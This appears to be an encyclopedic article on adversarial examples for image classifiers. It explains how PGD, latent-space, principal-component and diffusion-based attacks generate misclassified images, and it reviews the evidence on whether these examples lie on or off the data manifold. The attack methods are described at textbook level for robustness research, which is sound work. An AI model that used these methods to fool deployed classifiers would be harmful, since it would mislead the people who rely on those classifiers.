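# On-manifold and off-manifold adversarial examples and their link to generalization error

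## What do "on the manifold" and "off the manifold" mean?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. Images are the standard case. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported the effect in deep neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They added faint, carefully computed patterns to photographs that the image classifier AlexNet had labelled correctly, and AlexNet then labelled every altered photograph in their figure an ostrich.

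One family of explanations for adversarial examples starts from the observation that natural data, such as photographs and handwritten digits, seem to fill only a thin region of the space of all possible inputs. Mathematicians call a smooth set of this kind a manifold, so this region is called the data manifold. An altered image may lie on the manifold, meaning that a camera or a pen could have produced it, or just off it, where no data occur. The difference affects how adversarial examples relate to generalization error, the rate at which a classifier errs on fresh data, because fresh data come only from the manifold.

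### Classifiers, budgets and attacks

A classifier is a function $f$ that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. An image is represented by $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, with one number per pixel for a grey image and three for a colour image, and $d$ is called the ambient dimension. Images in MNIST, a standard test collection of handwritten digits, measure 28 by 28 pixels, so $d$ is 784. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, $d$ is 3,072. Each possible image is a point in a $d$-dimensional space. The classifier divides that space into regions, each with its own label, and the surface where regions meet is the decision boundary.

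To fool the classifier, an attacker moves a point across the boundary while keeping the move small. Two common measures of the move's size are the L2 norm, which is ordinary straight-line distance, and the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single coordinate. The attacker's budget, written $\epsilon$, is the largest move allowed in the chosen norm. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) justified the L-infinity norm by the way computers store images: an 8-bit file discards differences below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not react to them. The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is somewhat larger, at 8/255. If all 3,072 coordinates change by that much, the changes add up to an L2 distance of about 1.7.

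Whether a change to an image fools a classifier depends far more on the change's direction than on its size. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to MNIST digits until people could hardly read them, and a classifier still got about half of them right. Adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced the targeted networks' accuracy to zero.

The standard way to find such a direction is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone. It starts from an input $x$ with true label $y$ and a loss $L$, a number that grows as the classifier does worse on $y$. At each step the attacker works out which way to nudge each coordinate to raise the loss, nudges them all by a small amount $\alpha$, and pulls the result back inside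 the budget:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters, $S$ for the set of allowed changes and $\Pi$ for the pull back. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that other gradient-based searches would do little better. The rule does not refer to the data manifold, so PGD searches all small changes alike. A misclassified input found this way is a regular adversarial example.

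Adversarial training puts the same search inside the training loop:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which makes the worst allowed change $\delta$ to each training input. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered inputs.

Test error is the share of fresh inputs from the data distribution that a classifier gets wrong, and it is the usual estimate of generalization error. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right under a stated attack and budget. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, since someone may find a stronger attack.

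A network's accuracy on unaltered images can be much higher than its accuracy on attacked ones. Salvatore and colleagues examine a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network that labels 94.78% of test images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0% at a budget of 8/255. Adversarial training has narrowed the gap but not closed it. Among the CIFAR-10 networks that Bunzel (2026) takes from the public leaderboard RobustBench in *VanillaBench*, the most robust labels 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.28% of attacked ones correctly.

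### Two line segments in a plane

*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) describes data that lie on line segments in a plane. Picturing just two such segments makes it much less puzzling that a classifier could be right on nearly every new image and still make a mistake right beside each one.

Suppose the blue class lies on the horizontal axis from −2 to −1 and the red class lies on the same axis from 1 to 2. The true rule, which a competent person would apply anywhere in the plane, is that points left of the vertical axis are blue and points right of it are red. All training data lie on the two segments, so training pushes the learned boundary to pass somewhere through the gap between them. Above and below the horizontal axis there are no training examples, so the boundary there is an extrapolation.

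Suppose training settles on a shallow line through the origin that rises one unit for every ten across, with blue above it and red below. This classifier makes no errors on the segments, so its test error is zero. Now take the blue point at −1 and move it straight down by 0.11. It crosses the learned line and the classifier calls it red, though by the true rule it is still plainly blue. A vertical move of 0.21 does the same to any point on either segment. At that budget the classifier has perfect test accuracy and a robust accuracy of zero. (Why a trained boundary should lean towards the data like this, a phenomenon known as boundary tilting, is a separate question.)

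If the learned boundary is instead vertical and cuts the blue segment at −1.05, the last twentieth of the segment falls on the red side. An attacker can take the correctly classified point at −1.1 and move it 0.06 to the right along the segment, into a stretch where blue data occur but the classifier labels them red. If blue data are spread evenly over the segment, one in twenty new blue inputs will be misclassified even without an attacker.

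The two segments in this drawing together form the data manifold. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) likewise defines the data manifold as the union of one manifold per class. The intrinsic dimension, $k$, is the number of independent directions in which the data vary locally; on a segment it is 1. At any point, directions along the manifold are called tangent directions, and directions perpendicular to it are called normal directions. A smooth manifold has $k$ independent tangent directions at every point and $d - k$ normal ones (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk*), and $d - k$ is called the codimension.

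In the plane the codimension is only 1, but for images it is much larger. Haldar and colleagues ran three standard estimators on MNIST and got intrinsic dimensions between about 13 and 38, against an ambient dimension of 784. For CIFAR-10 they got between 9 and 32, against 3,072. The estimates vary a good deal, and researchers disagree about what the manifold of natural images is, but by any of these estimates the normal directions outnumber the tangent ones by roughly twenty to one or more.

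The last piece of geometry is the tube, the set of all inputs within distance $\epsilon$ of the manifold $M$:

$$M^{\epsilon} = \{x : \inf_{z \in M} \|x - z\| \le \epsilon\}$$

The tube around a line segment in the plane is shaped like a sausage. The segment has no area, but if its length is 1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the tube has an area of about 0.23. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell stress that, in general, a manifold of dimension $k$ has a tube of the full dimension $d$. They define an adversarial example as any point in the tube around one class that the classifier assigns to a different class. A classifier that is correct everywhere on the manifold therefore meets only a small part of the requirement for robustness, which is to be correct throughout the tube.

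An off-manifold adversarial example is a misclassified point in the tube but not on the manifold. The step from a data point to such an example can be slanted rather than normal to the manifold, although in the drawing it is normal. Zhang and colleagues construct a case on a single segment where the learned boundary stays well away from the data except at $n$ narrow notches, where it comes within $\epsilon/2$. No point is vulnerable to a step along the segment. The notches cover only $1/n$ of the segment in total, so as $n$ grows, almost no point is vulnerable to a perpendicular step either. But the notches also get closer together, and once $n$ is large enough, a slanted step can take every data point to a misclassified point within $\epsilon$.

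### Keeping the true label

The on-manifold kind needs a more careful definition, and Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, supply it. Let $x$ be an input with label $y$. An on-manifold adversarial example for $x$ is an altered version $\tilde{x}$ with

$$f(\tilde{x}) \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad p(y \mid \tilde{x}) > p(y' \mid \tilde{x}) \ \text{ for every other label } y'.$$

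So the classifier is wrong, while the true distribution of the data still favours the original label. $p(y \mid \tilde{x})$ is the probability that an image identical to $\tilde{x}$ has the label $y$. For example, if 70 out of 100 people who wrote the same scrawl meant a 5 and 30 meant a 6, then 5 is still the correct label.

Stutz and colleagues illustrate the need for the label condition with handwritten digits. Suppose the lower stroke of a clear 5 is gradually curled further round, so that every version along the way is a digit somebody might write. Eventually the loop closes and the digit becomes a 6. A classifier that now outputs "6" is correct, even though its answer differs from the starting label. Without the label condition, this would count as a successful attack, and even a perfect classifier would count as vulnerable, because a path along the manifold can lead from one class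 into another.

For regular adversarial examples, the perturbation budget is supposed to keep the true label from changing. Shifting each pixel by an amount the eye can't detect doesn't turn a 5 into a 6. Movement along the manifold has no such safeguard, because it changes what the image shows. The condition depends on the true distribution $p$, which nobody knows for real images, so experimenters have to approximate it.

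The formula doesn't define a correct label off the manifold, because the data distribution gives those points probability zero and $p(y \mid \tilde{x})$ is undefined there. The label must be defined another way. Haldar and colleagues use an "oracle", meaning the judgement a human would make about any input. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use the class that the point lies close to, which works as long as the classes are more than $2\epsilon$ apart.

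### From rare pockets to the manifold

The earliest explanation of adversarial examples used the word "manifold" in a looser sense. Szegedy and colleagues described them as low-probability "pockets" in the manifold that the network represents, too rare to find by random sampling. They compared them to the rational numbers, which are extremely rare among the real numbers but lie arbitrarily close to every one of them. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, later illustrated the analogy with a classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative but gets every rational number wrong. A number drawn at random is irrational with probability one, so random testing would reveal no errors, even though there are misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to every input. They noted that the analogy doesn't explain why training would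 produce such a strange rule.

Goodfellow and colleagues had already found evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in fine pockets. When they moved an image of a digit further in an adversarial direction, the network kept giving the wrong label over a wide range of distances, so the mistakes fill broad regions. In their account, networks behave too much like linear functions and classify correctly only on a thin manifold around the data. Tanay and Griffin rejected the linear explanation but agreed that the data cover only a submanifold of image space. They argued that a class boundary extending beyond this submanifold can run very close to the data.

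By 2017, the idea that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold had become a working assumption. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) built a detector on it in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*. They reasoned that since earlier work had shown that moving along the manifold can change an image's true label, and adversarial changes leave the true label alone, adversarial changes must push images off the manifold. This argument is weak because moving along the manifold doesn't always change the label. A handwritten 5 can lean over or grow thicker and still be a 5. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) treated the off-manifold account as one hypothesis among several, and they found mistakes on the manifold itself in an artificial dataset of two concentric spheres.

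Stutz and colleagues observed that the off-manifold account was widely accepted, but that only one earlier paper had offered experimental evidence for it. They made two claims that became the subject of most of the later dispute. The first is that regular adversarial examples leave the data manifold. The second is that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary test errors, the same mistakes that a large enough test set would reveal. If both are true, robustness to regular attacks and accuracy on new data depend on how a classifier behaves in different parts of the input space, and there is no obvious reason why improving one should worsen the other.

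Both claims must be made more precise before anyone can test them. A manifold has no volume in the space around it, so almost any change to the pixels, including random noise, leaves it. The claim that attacks leave the manifold is therefore interesting only as a claim about how far they move off it, relative to the size of the change. The claim about test errors is nearly true by definition, because the definition doesn't limit the size of the change, so any clearly labelled point on the manifold that the classifier gets wrong is an adversarial version of some other member of its class. Experiments and proofs can settle whether a classifier with fewer test errors also has fewer inputs with an on-manifold mistake nearby.

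## How are adversarial examples made that stay on the manifold?

These experiments need misclassified images that lie on the data manifold. PGD doesn't provide them, and nobody has an equation that separates possible photographs from all other grids of pixels. Researchers usually substitute a generative model, a program that turns a short list of numbers into an image. If the program can produce only realistic images, an attacker who changes the list rather than the pixels will stay on the manifold.

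### Searching the latent code

A generative model's decoder produces an image from a short list of numbers, called the image's latent code and written $z$. An encoder computes the code from an image. Stutz and colleagues built a latent-space attack from an encoder and a decoder.

Suppose the attacker starts from a handwritten 5 that the classifier labels correctly. The encoder turns the image $x$ into its code, $z = \mathrm{enc}(x)$, which for a small grey image may hold only ten numbers. The attacker adds a small change $\zeta$ to the code, decodes $z + \zeta$ into a new image, and computes the classifier's loss on it. The gradient of the loss with respect to $\zeta$ gives the change to the code that raises the loss fastest. The attacker takes a step that way, trims $\zeta$ so that no coordinate exceeds a budget $\eta$, and repeats until the classifier outputs a wrong label. The search as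 a whole is

$$\max_{\zeta}\ L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\, y\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta.$$

It remains to check that the new image still shows a 5. The pixel-space attack has almost the same form:

$$\max_{\delta}\ L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon,\ \ 0 \le x_i+\delta_i \le 1.$$

Stutz and colleagues ran both searches with the same optimiser, for 40 steps and from five random starts. What differs is where the attacker can go. By the chain rule, the gradient that the latent attack follows is

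$$\nabla_\zeta L = J^{\top}\, \nabla_{\tilde{x}} L,$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the decoded image and $J$ is the matrix of the decoder's partial derivatives. Each column of $J$ is the direction in which the image moves when one number in the code changes, so the columns are tangent directions of the set of images that the decoder can draw. Multiplying by $J^{\top}$ discards every part of the pixel gradient that is perpendicular to all of them. With 784 pixels and ten code numbers, the attacker loses at least 774 of the 784 independent directions open to PGD. It's no surprise, then, that Stutz and colleagues found on-manifold adversarial examples much harder to obtain than regular ones, and that the ones they did find usually involved larger changes to the pixels.

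### Letters from a known generator

All of this assumes that the decoder reproduces the true manifold. Stutz and colleagues made a dataset, FONTS, for which it certainly does. They took the capital letters A to J from 1,000 fonts and gave each letter 112 random combinations of shift, shear, scaling and rotation (up to a quarter turn either way), which produced 1.12 million images of 28 by 28 pixels. A differentiable program that applies these transformations serves as a perfect decoder, so gradients can pass through it.

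Six numbers fix the transformation: two each for shift and shear, one for scale and one for rotation. The manifold of FONTS is therefore a collection of 10,000 six-dimensional sheets, one for each letter in each font, inside a space of 784 dimensions. An attack on a letter A slides it along its own sheet until the classifier fails, and the result is the same A, turned or slanted a little further. The label is nearly safe too, since the experimenters know which letter they started from. (Nearly, because an H on its side can look a lot like an I with serifs.)

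### Learned generators

For real data the decoder has to come from training. Stutz and colleagues used three collections: handwritten digits from EMNIST, an enlarged successor to MNIST; small grey pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST; and celebrity faces from CelebA, shrunk to 56 by 48 pixels and sorted into male and female. For each class in each collection they trained a separate VAE-GAN, a model with three networks. The encoder and decoder learn to compress an image into a code and rebuild it. The third network, the discriminator, learns to tell rebuilt images from real ones, and the decoder learns to defeat it. The decoder's training loss is

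$$\lambda\,\|x - \mathrm{dec}(z)\|_1 - \log \mathrm{dis}(\mathrm{dec}(z)),$$

where the first term penalises differences from the original and the second penalises images that the discriminator recognises as artificial. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance, and it needed adjusting by hand: 2.5 for most EMNIST digits, but 5.6 for the digit 1 and 2.25 for the 8. A further penalty, on the encoder, keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution. During an attack, Stutz and colleagues also kept every code number between −2 and 2, so that the search stayed among codes of the sort that the decoder had met in training.

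Many of the resulting images make sense as pictures. One attack removed the tail of an 8 and another the collar of a pullover, where PGD would have added faint noise. But a learned decoder only approximates the true generator. Stutz and colleagues could compare the two on FONTS, where they had the true generator and also trained VAE-GANs. Attacks through the true generator moved and turned whole letters, while attacks through the learned decoder mostly changed small details or the boldness of strokes. One produced a misshapen A that no font or transformation in the dataset would give. On CelebA, the faces were plainly flawed. A flawed image that fools a classifier may well be an off-manifold adversarial example, even though it came from a decoder.

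The encoder adds an error of its own. Even with $\zeta$ set to zero, the attack starts from $\mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(x))$, a reconstruction, and not from $x$. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, worked out the effect for a linear generative model. Such a model describes data by their principal components, the perpendicular directions along which they vary most, then second most, and so on. It keeps the first $q$ and treats the rest as noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If the data have variance $\lambda_i$ along a direction that the model keeps, the reconstructions have variance

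$$\frac{(\lambda_i - \sigma^2)^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

With $\lambda_i = 4$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the variance falls from 4 to 2.25, and along the discarded directions it falls to zero. The reconstructions therefore cluster more tightly around the average image than the data do, even before the attack. This distortion vanishes only if the data lie exactly in a $q$-dimensional flat subspace. A classifier may fail on a reconstruction because of this distortion alone, so an experimenter who wants to attribute the failure to the search should also classify the unperturbed reconstructions.

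Training one model per class is meant to preserve the label, since a decoder trained only on 5s should draw only 5s. This is weaker than the definition of an on-manifold adversarial example requires. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule turns the definition's label condition into $p(\tilde{x} \mid y) > p(\tilde{x} \mid y')$, so the image must be likelier as a 5 than as any other digit. A good decoder for 5s guarantees only that the image is plausible as a 5, and the image may be at least as plausible as a 6. The most effective attacks will tend to end up where the two digits look alike.

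The problem gets worse without a separate model for each class. When Stutz and colleagues trained a single VAE-GAN on all classes, the codes for different digits shared one space with no clear borders. Even after they cut the budget from 0.3 to 0.1 to keep the attack near its starting point, some images turned into other digits. Classifiers trained on these images did slightly worse on fresh data than classifiers trained normally, because some of the training labels were wrong.

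### The principal-component attack

Xiao and colleagues also tested an attack that needs no encoder or decoder. It computes the principal components of the training images in one class and allows only changes that are combinations of the leading ones:

$$\max_{\|\Delta z\|_2 \le \epsilon}\ L\big(f(x + \Delta z^{\top} A_y),\, y\big).$$

The rows of $A_y$ are the leading components of class $y$. The attack starts from the real image $x$, so there is no reconstruction error. Because the components are perpendicular and have length 1, a change $\Delta z$ of a given length moves the image by the same L2 distance, so every change allowed here is also allowed in a regular L2 attack with the same $\epsilon$. Xiao and colleagues also ran the search on the trailing components, the directions in which the class varies least, as a stand-in for off-manifold attacks. The attack along the leading components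 was more effective.

Principal components approximate the manifold only crudely, because they span a flat space while the set of natural images is curved. For example, a handwritten 5 and the same 5 shifted three pixels to the right are both ordinary digits, but the point halfway between them in pixel space shows two overlapping grey 5s. A flat space that contains both digits must also contain this halfway image. The flat space also needs many more dimensions than the curved set inside it. On CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues used between 500 and 3,000 components out of 3,072, far more than any of Haldar and colleagues' estimates of the intrinsic dimension. It would be safer to describe these attacks as restricted to high-variance directions than as on-manifold.

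### Why the budgets can't be compared

The success rates of a latent-space attack and PGD on the same classifier are not directly comparable, because $\eta$ and $\epsilon$ measure different things. In the EMNIST experiments both were 0.3. For a pixel, 0.3 is nearly a third of the range from black to white. For a code number, it is 0.3 standard deviations of the distribution that the codes are supposed to follow. How much that changes the picture depends on the decoder.

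The budget $\eta$ has no fixed meaning for a given set of images. Replacing a decoder $\mathrm{dec}(z)$ with $\mathrm{dec}(z/10)$ and multiplying the encoder's output by ten leaves the generated images unchanged, but a budget of 3 then allows what a budget of 0.3 allowed before.

In practice, experimenters choose $\eta$ by judging how the generated images look. Xiao and colleagues used image quality to set latent budgets of 1 on MNIST, 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The pixel budgets were 0.3, 8/255 and 4/255, respectively. The latent budget for CIFAR-10 had to be small because larger changes to the code blurred the decoded images. If a latent attack at 0.1 beats PGD at 8/255, the classifier isn't necessarily weaker on the manifold than off it, because another choice of $\eta$ could reverse the order.

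Stutz and colleagues defend latent budgets by arguing that distance in the code is far more meaningful than distance in pixels. That seems right as a description of how different two pictures look, when the decoder is good. Latent budgets are also fine for comparing two classifiers under the same decoder and the same $\eta$, as Stutz and colleagues do when they compare on-manifold success rates with test error.

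### From random search to diffusion models

Before the gradient-based latent attack, *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (Zhao, Dua and Singh, 2017) used a simpler method that sampled the latent space at random. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Shu and colleagues, 2018) then removed the need for a starting image. An unrestricted adversarial example is any image that a classifier labels differently from a human judge, so a generator can create one from scratch. This definition sets no limit on how far an image may be from an original, but it depends on people agreeing about what the image shows.

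Both relied on generative adversarial networks, whose images often degrade when an attacker interferes with the generation. Recent attacks mostly use diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, usually guided by a text prompt. At each step, an attacker can add the gradient that makes a chosen wrong label more likely. The remaining denoising steps are meant to pull the picture back towards realistic images.

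Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, argue that this plain form of guidance often produces something close to a regular adversarial example, only drawn by a diffusion model. An ordinary classifier can be fooled by faint pixel patterns, so its gradient tends to add such a pattern to an otherwise normal picture. Their method, also called NatADiff, counters this in three ways. It averages the classifier's outputs over altered copies of the image, such as crops and rotations, which weakens the effect of fine patterns. It repeatedly adds noise back and removes it again in the middle of the process, so that the model can repair the image. It also steers the image towards the border between the true class and the target class by mixing two prompts.

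For a tiger that a classifier should mistake for toilet paper, the prompts are "tiger" and "toilet paper and tiger". Let $v_y$ be the difference that the first prompt makes to the model's noise estimate, and $v_{y,\tilde{y}}$ the difference that the second makes. With the settings that Collins and colleagues used, the combined guidance is

$$7.5\,\big[(1-\mu)\,v_y + \mu\,v_{y,\tilde{y}}\big], \qquad \mu = 0.2.$$

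The image should then pick up some features of toilet paper while remaining a picture of a tiger. The reason for adding these features is that many ordinary test errors seem to arise when a photograph contains something that usually goes with another class.

Collins and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance (FID) to test whether the images resemble real test errors. FID compares two sets of images by the mean and covariance of their features in a fixed neural network, and a lower score means the sets are more alike. The reference sets were ImageNet-A, a collection of real photographs that ImageNet classifiers get wrong, and ImageNet's ordinary validation set. The attacks in the table used the gradients of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier.

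| Images | ResNet-50 error | FID to ImageNet-A | FID to ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 5.3% | 94.7 | 58.0 |
| Plain guidance, random target | 99.6% | 92.4 | 48.9 |
| NatADiff, random target | 96.9% | 77.3 | 66.5 |
| Plain guidance, similar target | 99.9% | 92.7 | 50.2 |
| NatADiff, similar target | 99.3% | 95.9 | 51.4 |
| DiffAttack (alters a photograph) | 92.5% | 76.8 | 64.1 |

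With random targets, NatADiff's images are clearly closer to known test errors than those from plain guidance. With targets that resemble the true class, such as another breed of dog, the advantage disappears. DiffAttack, an earlier method that starts from a real photograph, does as well as the better version of NatADiff. Collins and colleagues attribute this to the photographs DiffAttack starts from, but that explanation doesn't fit their own figures, because those photographs score 94.7 before the attack.

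Steering towards class borders also contributes less than the design suggests. With $\mu$ set to zero and everything else unchanged, the FID to ImageNet-A was 78.9, compared with 77.3 at $\mu = 0.2$, so most of the gain over plain guidance must come from the other changes. FID also compares whole sets of images, so a low value can't establish that any single image lies on the manifold.

Purification gives better evidence that NatADiff's images differ in kind from regular adversarial examples. In purification, a diffusion model adds some noise to an image and then removes it before classification, which should erase faint patterns but leave the content intact. After purification, ResNet-50 still misclassified 56.3% of NatADiff's random-target images and 71.3% of its similar-target images, compared with 35.0% for plain guidance with random targets and 21.9% for PGD. Purification itself causes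 some errors, so the lowest of these figures may include few attacks that survived it.

NatADiff images don't always keep their intended class either. Collins and colleagues showed 22 people 60 NatADiff images each, drawn from 148 easily recognised classes. The participants reported the true class 91% of the time, the target class 7% and neither 2%, so roughly one image in eleven wasn't an adversarial example. Larger values of $\mu$ fooled more classifiers but also produced images that contained both the true and target objects, or only the target. Random targets led to visible artefacts in attacks on ViT-H, the strongest classifier in the study, and Collins and colleagues accept that these artefacts inflated the success rate.

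*VENOM* (Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao, 2025) aims to keep the image intact. The user writes a prompt describing the image and chooses the wrong label that the classifier should give. During denoising, the method adds the classifier's gradient, smoothed by a running average over earlier steps. It stops adding the gradient once the unfinished image fools the classifier, and resumes if later denoising undoes the effect. In a test with 2,330 images, VENOM fooled ResNet-50 99.18% of the time, with an FID of 14.49, compared with 34.25 for plain guidance.

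That FID isn't comparable with the values in the table, because Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues measured it against images that the same diffusion model generated from the same noise without an attack. It reflects how little the attack changed the images, and a faint off-manifold pattern would also change them little. After purification the attack's success rate fell to about 45%, so a good part of VENOM's effect probably comes from such patterns.

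Even 45% overstates what survives, because ResNet-50 misclassified 28% of the unattacked images. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues had already discarded more than half of ImageNet's 1,000 labels as too ambiguous for the diffusion model; with all the labels, ResNet-50 misclassified 60% of the unattacked images. NatADiff uses a version of the same model, Stable Diffusion, but its 5.3% baseline comes from real photographs. When Collins and colleagues ran NatADiff on 50 images with very weak classifier guidance, ResNet-50 misclassified 38% of them, and eight classifiers that the attack hadn't targeted misclassified between 26% and 38%. Most of those errors probably had little to do with the attack.

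It is unclear how to count such images. If an unattacked picture is realistic and shows what the prompt asked for, a classifier's mistake on it is an ordinary test error, and the attack wasn't needed. If the picture is garbled, it isn't on the manifold and shouldn't count. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues judged that two of the rival methods they tested spoiled nearly half of their images. They also judged that nobody can fairly compare how well these attacks transfer to other classifiers until people have filtered out the spoiled images by hand.

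## Do ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold?

PGD doesn't constrain its adversarial examples to lie on or off the data manifold. Checking where they lie requires a dataset whose manifold is known, or at least a good local approximation of the manifold. Two groups have made such measurements, and both found that ordinary attacks leave the manifold at nearly a right angle. In a space with many dimensions, random noise also leaves at nearly a right angle, so this finding is weaker support for the off-manifold account of adversarial examples than it seems.

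### Projecting attacked images back

Stutz and colleagues used their letter dataset, FONTS, because its generator is exact. They attacked test letters with a pixel budget of 0.3 and collected 4,377 regular adversarial examples. For each example $\tilde{x}$, they looked for the nearest image that the generator could draw:

$$\pi(\tilde{x}) = \mathrm{dec}(\tilde{z}), \qquad \tilde{z} = \arg\min_z \|\mathrm{dec}(z) - \tilde{x}\|_2.$$

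The search took 100 gradient steps and varied only the six transformation parameters, keeping the original font and letter. The distance from $\tilde{x}$ to its projection $\pi(\tilde{x})$ measures how far the attack moved the image off the manifold. If an attack rotated a letter slightly and added noise, the projection would be the rotated letter, and this distance would be smaller than the size of the whole perturbation.

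The projection of an adversarial example onto the manifold was nearly always the original test image, so the example's distance to the manifold was about the same as the length of the perturbation. By Pythagoras's theorem, the part of the perturbation along the manifold must then have been close to zero.

The classifier had labelled the original letters correctly, so removing the off-manifold part of the perturbation also removes the mistake. This rules out the explanation that PGD merely finds noisy copies of letters that the network gets wrong anyway. However, the measurement covers only the six-dimensional sheet for one letter in one font, and a different font might contain a closer image.

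EMNIST has no exact generator, so Stutz and colleagues approximated the manifold. For each of 3,837 attacked digits, they took the 50 nearest neighbours in the dataset, constructed the flat space through the original image and those neighbours, and projected the attacked digit onto it by least squares. The distance from the attacked digit to its projection again matched the length of the perturbation. The 667 adversarial examples from the latent-space attack lay closer to the flat space, so even this crude approximation seems to capture some of the manifold's shape.

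Stutz and colleagues also offer a reason to expect a right angle. Suppose that after training, the expected loss $g$ is constant on the manifold around $x$. For any nearby point $x'$ on the manifold, the mean value theorem gives

$$0 = g(x') - g(x) = \langle \nabla g(\xi),\, x' - x\rangle$$

for some $\xi$ on the line between the two points. As $x'$ approaches $x$, the difference $x' - x$ lines up with a tangent direction and $\xi$ approaches $x$. The gradient at $x$ is therefore perpendicular to every tangent direction, and an attack that follows the gradient sets off perpendicular to the manifold.

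The argument that adversarial examples leave the manifold depends on a loss that is positive but flat along the manifold, which real networks achieve only roughly. If the loss were exactly zero there, $x$ would be a minimum in every direction, because the usual training loss can't be negative, and the gradient would vanish. Attacks with an L-infinity budget also tend to use little more than the sign of each gradient coordinate, which changes the direction. In the plane, for example, a gradient of (1, 3) is perpendicular to a tangent of (3, −1), but the sign vector (1, 1) has a fifth of its squared length along that tangent.

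### Measuring angles on two circles

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell measured the angle directly on an artificial dataset called CIRCLES. Its two classes lie on concentric circles of radius 1 and 3. Both circles lie in one plane of a $d$-dimensional space, and all other coordinates are zero. The intrinsic dimension is 1, so the codimension is $d - 1$, and adding more zero coordinates increases it.

They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units on 1,000 random points from each circle. They then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, here of length 1, in a direction computed from the loss gradient. They measured the angle between each step and the normal space, the set of all normal directions at the starting point. Depending on the codimension, an average of 88% to 97% of the steps across 20 retrained networks were within 10 degrees of the normal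 space, and nearly all were within 20 degrees.

At codimension 1, the only normal directions are inward and outward along the radius, and one of them is the shortest way to the other class. Even against the best possible boundary here, a circle of radius 2, an attacker would step along the radius, so a perpendicular step isn't evidence that the boundary is badly placed. At higher codimensions, the normal space contains both the radius and all the empty coordinates, so the angle alone doesn't distinguish an attack that moves toward the other class from one that exploits directions in which the data don't vary.

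The angle also depends on the attack and on how the network was trained. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell put two classes on parallel lines in a plane and trained a network adversarially. The one-step attack still moved perpendicular to the lines, but PGD moved in both the normal and tangent directions and ended up closer to its starting line than the one-step attack did. They infer that the gradient was perpendicular to the lines at the data but curved in tangent directions just off it.

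### How perpendicular is random noise?

Neither experiment means much without knowing what a random perturbation would do. Take a random direction in $d$ dimensions, with every direction equally likely, and represent it by a vector $u$ of length 1. The squares of its coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each has the same average, $1/d$. Rotate the axes so that the first $k$ of them span the tangent directions. Then

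$$\mathbb{E}\left[u_1^2 + \dots + u_k^2\right] = \frac{k}{d}.$$

On average, the share of a random direction's squared length that lies along the manifold equals the manifold's intrinsic dimension divided by the number of pixel values. For CIFAR-10, with an assumed intrinsic dimension of 20, this is 20/3,072, or about 0.65%, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points. A typical random direction is therefore less than 5 degrees from perpendicular to the manifold. Noise that randomly raises or lowers each pixel value by 8/255 moves the image about 0.14 along the manifold and 1.73 perpendicular to it.

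The same calculation gives a baseline for CIRCLES:

| Codimension | Attack steps within 10° of normal | Random directions within 10° of normal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | 99.99% |

At codimensions 1 and 10, the attack is far more perpendicular to the manifold than a random direction would be. At 100, the two are almost equally perpendicular. At 500, the attack is less perpendicular than a random direction. About 7% of attack steps deviate from the normal space by more than 10 degrees, compared with roughly one in 10,000 random directions. The attack therefore points more along the manifold than noise does, even though it looks nearly perpendicular. Image datasets have codimensions in the hundreds or thousands, so the last two rows are the relevant ones.

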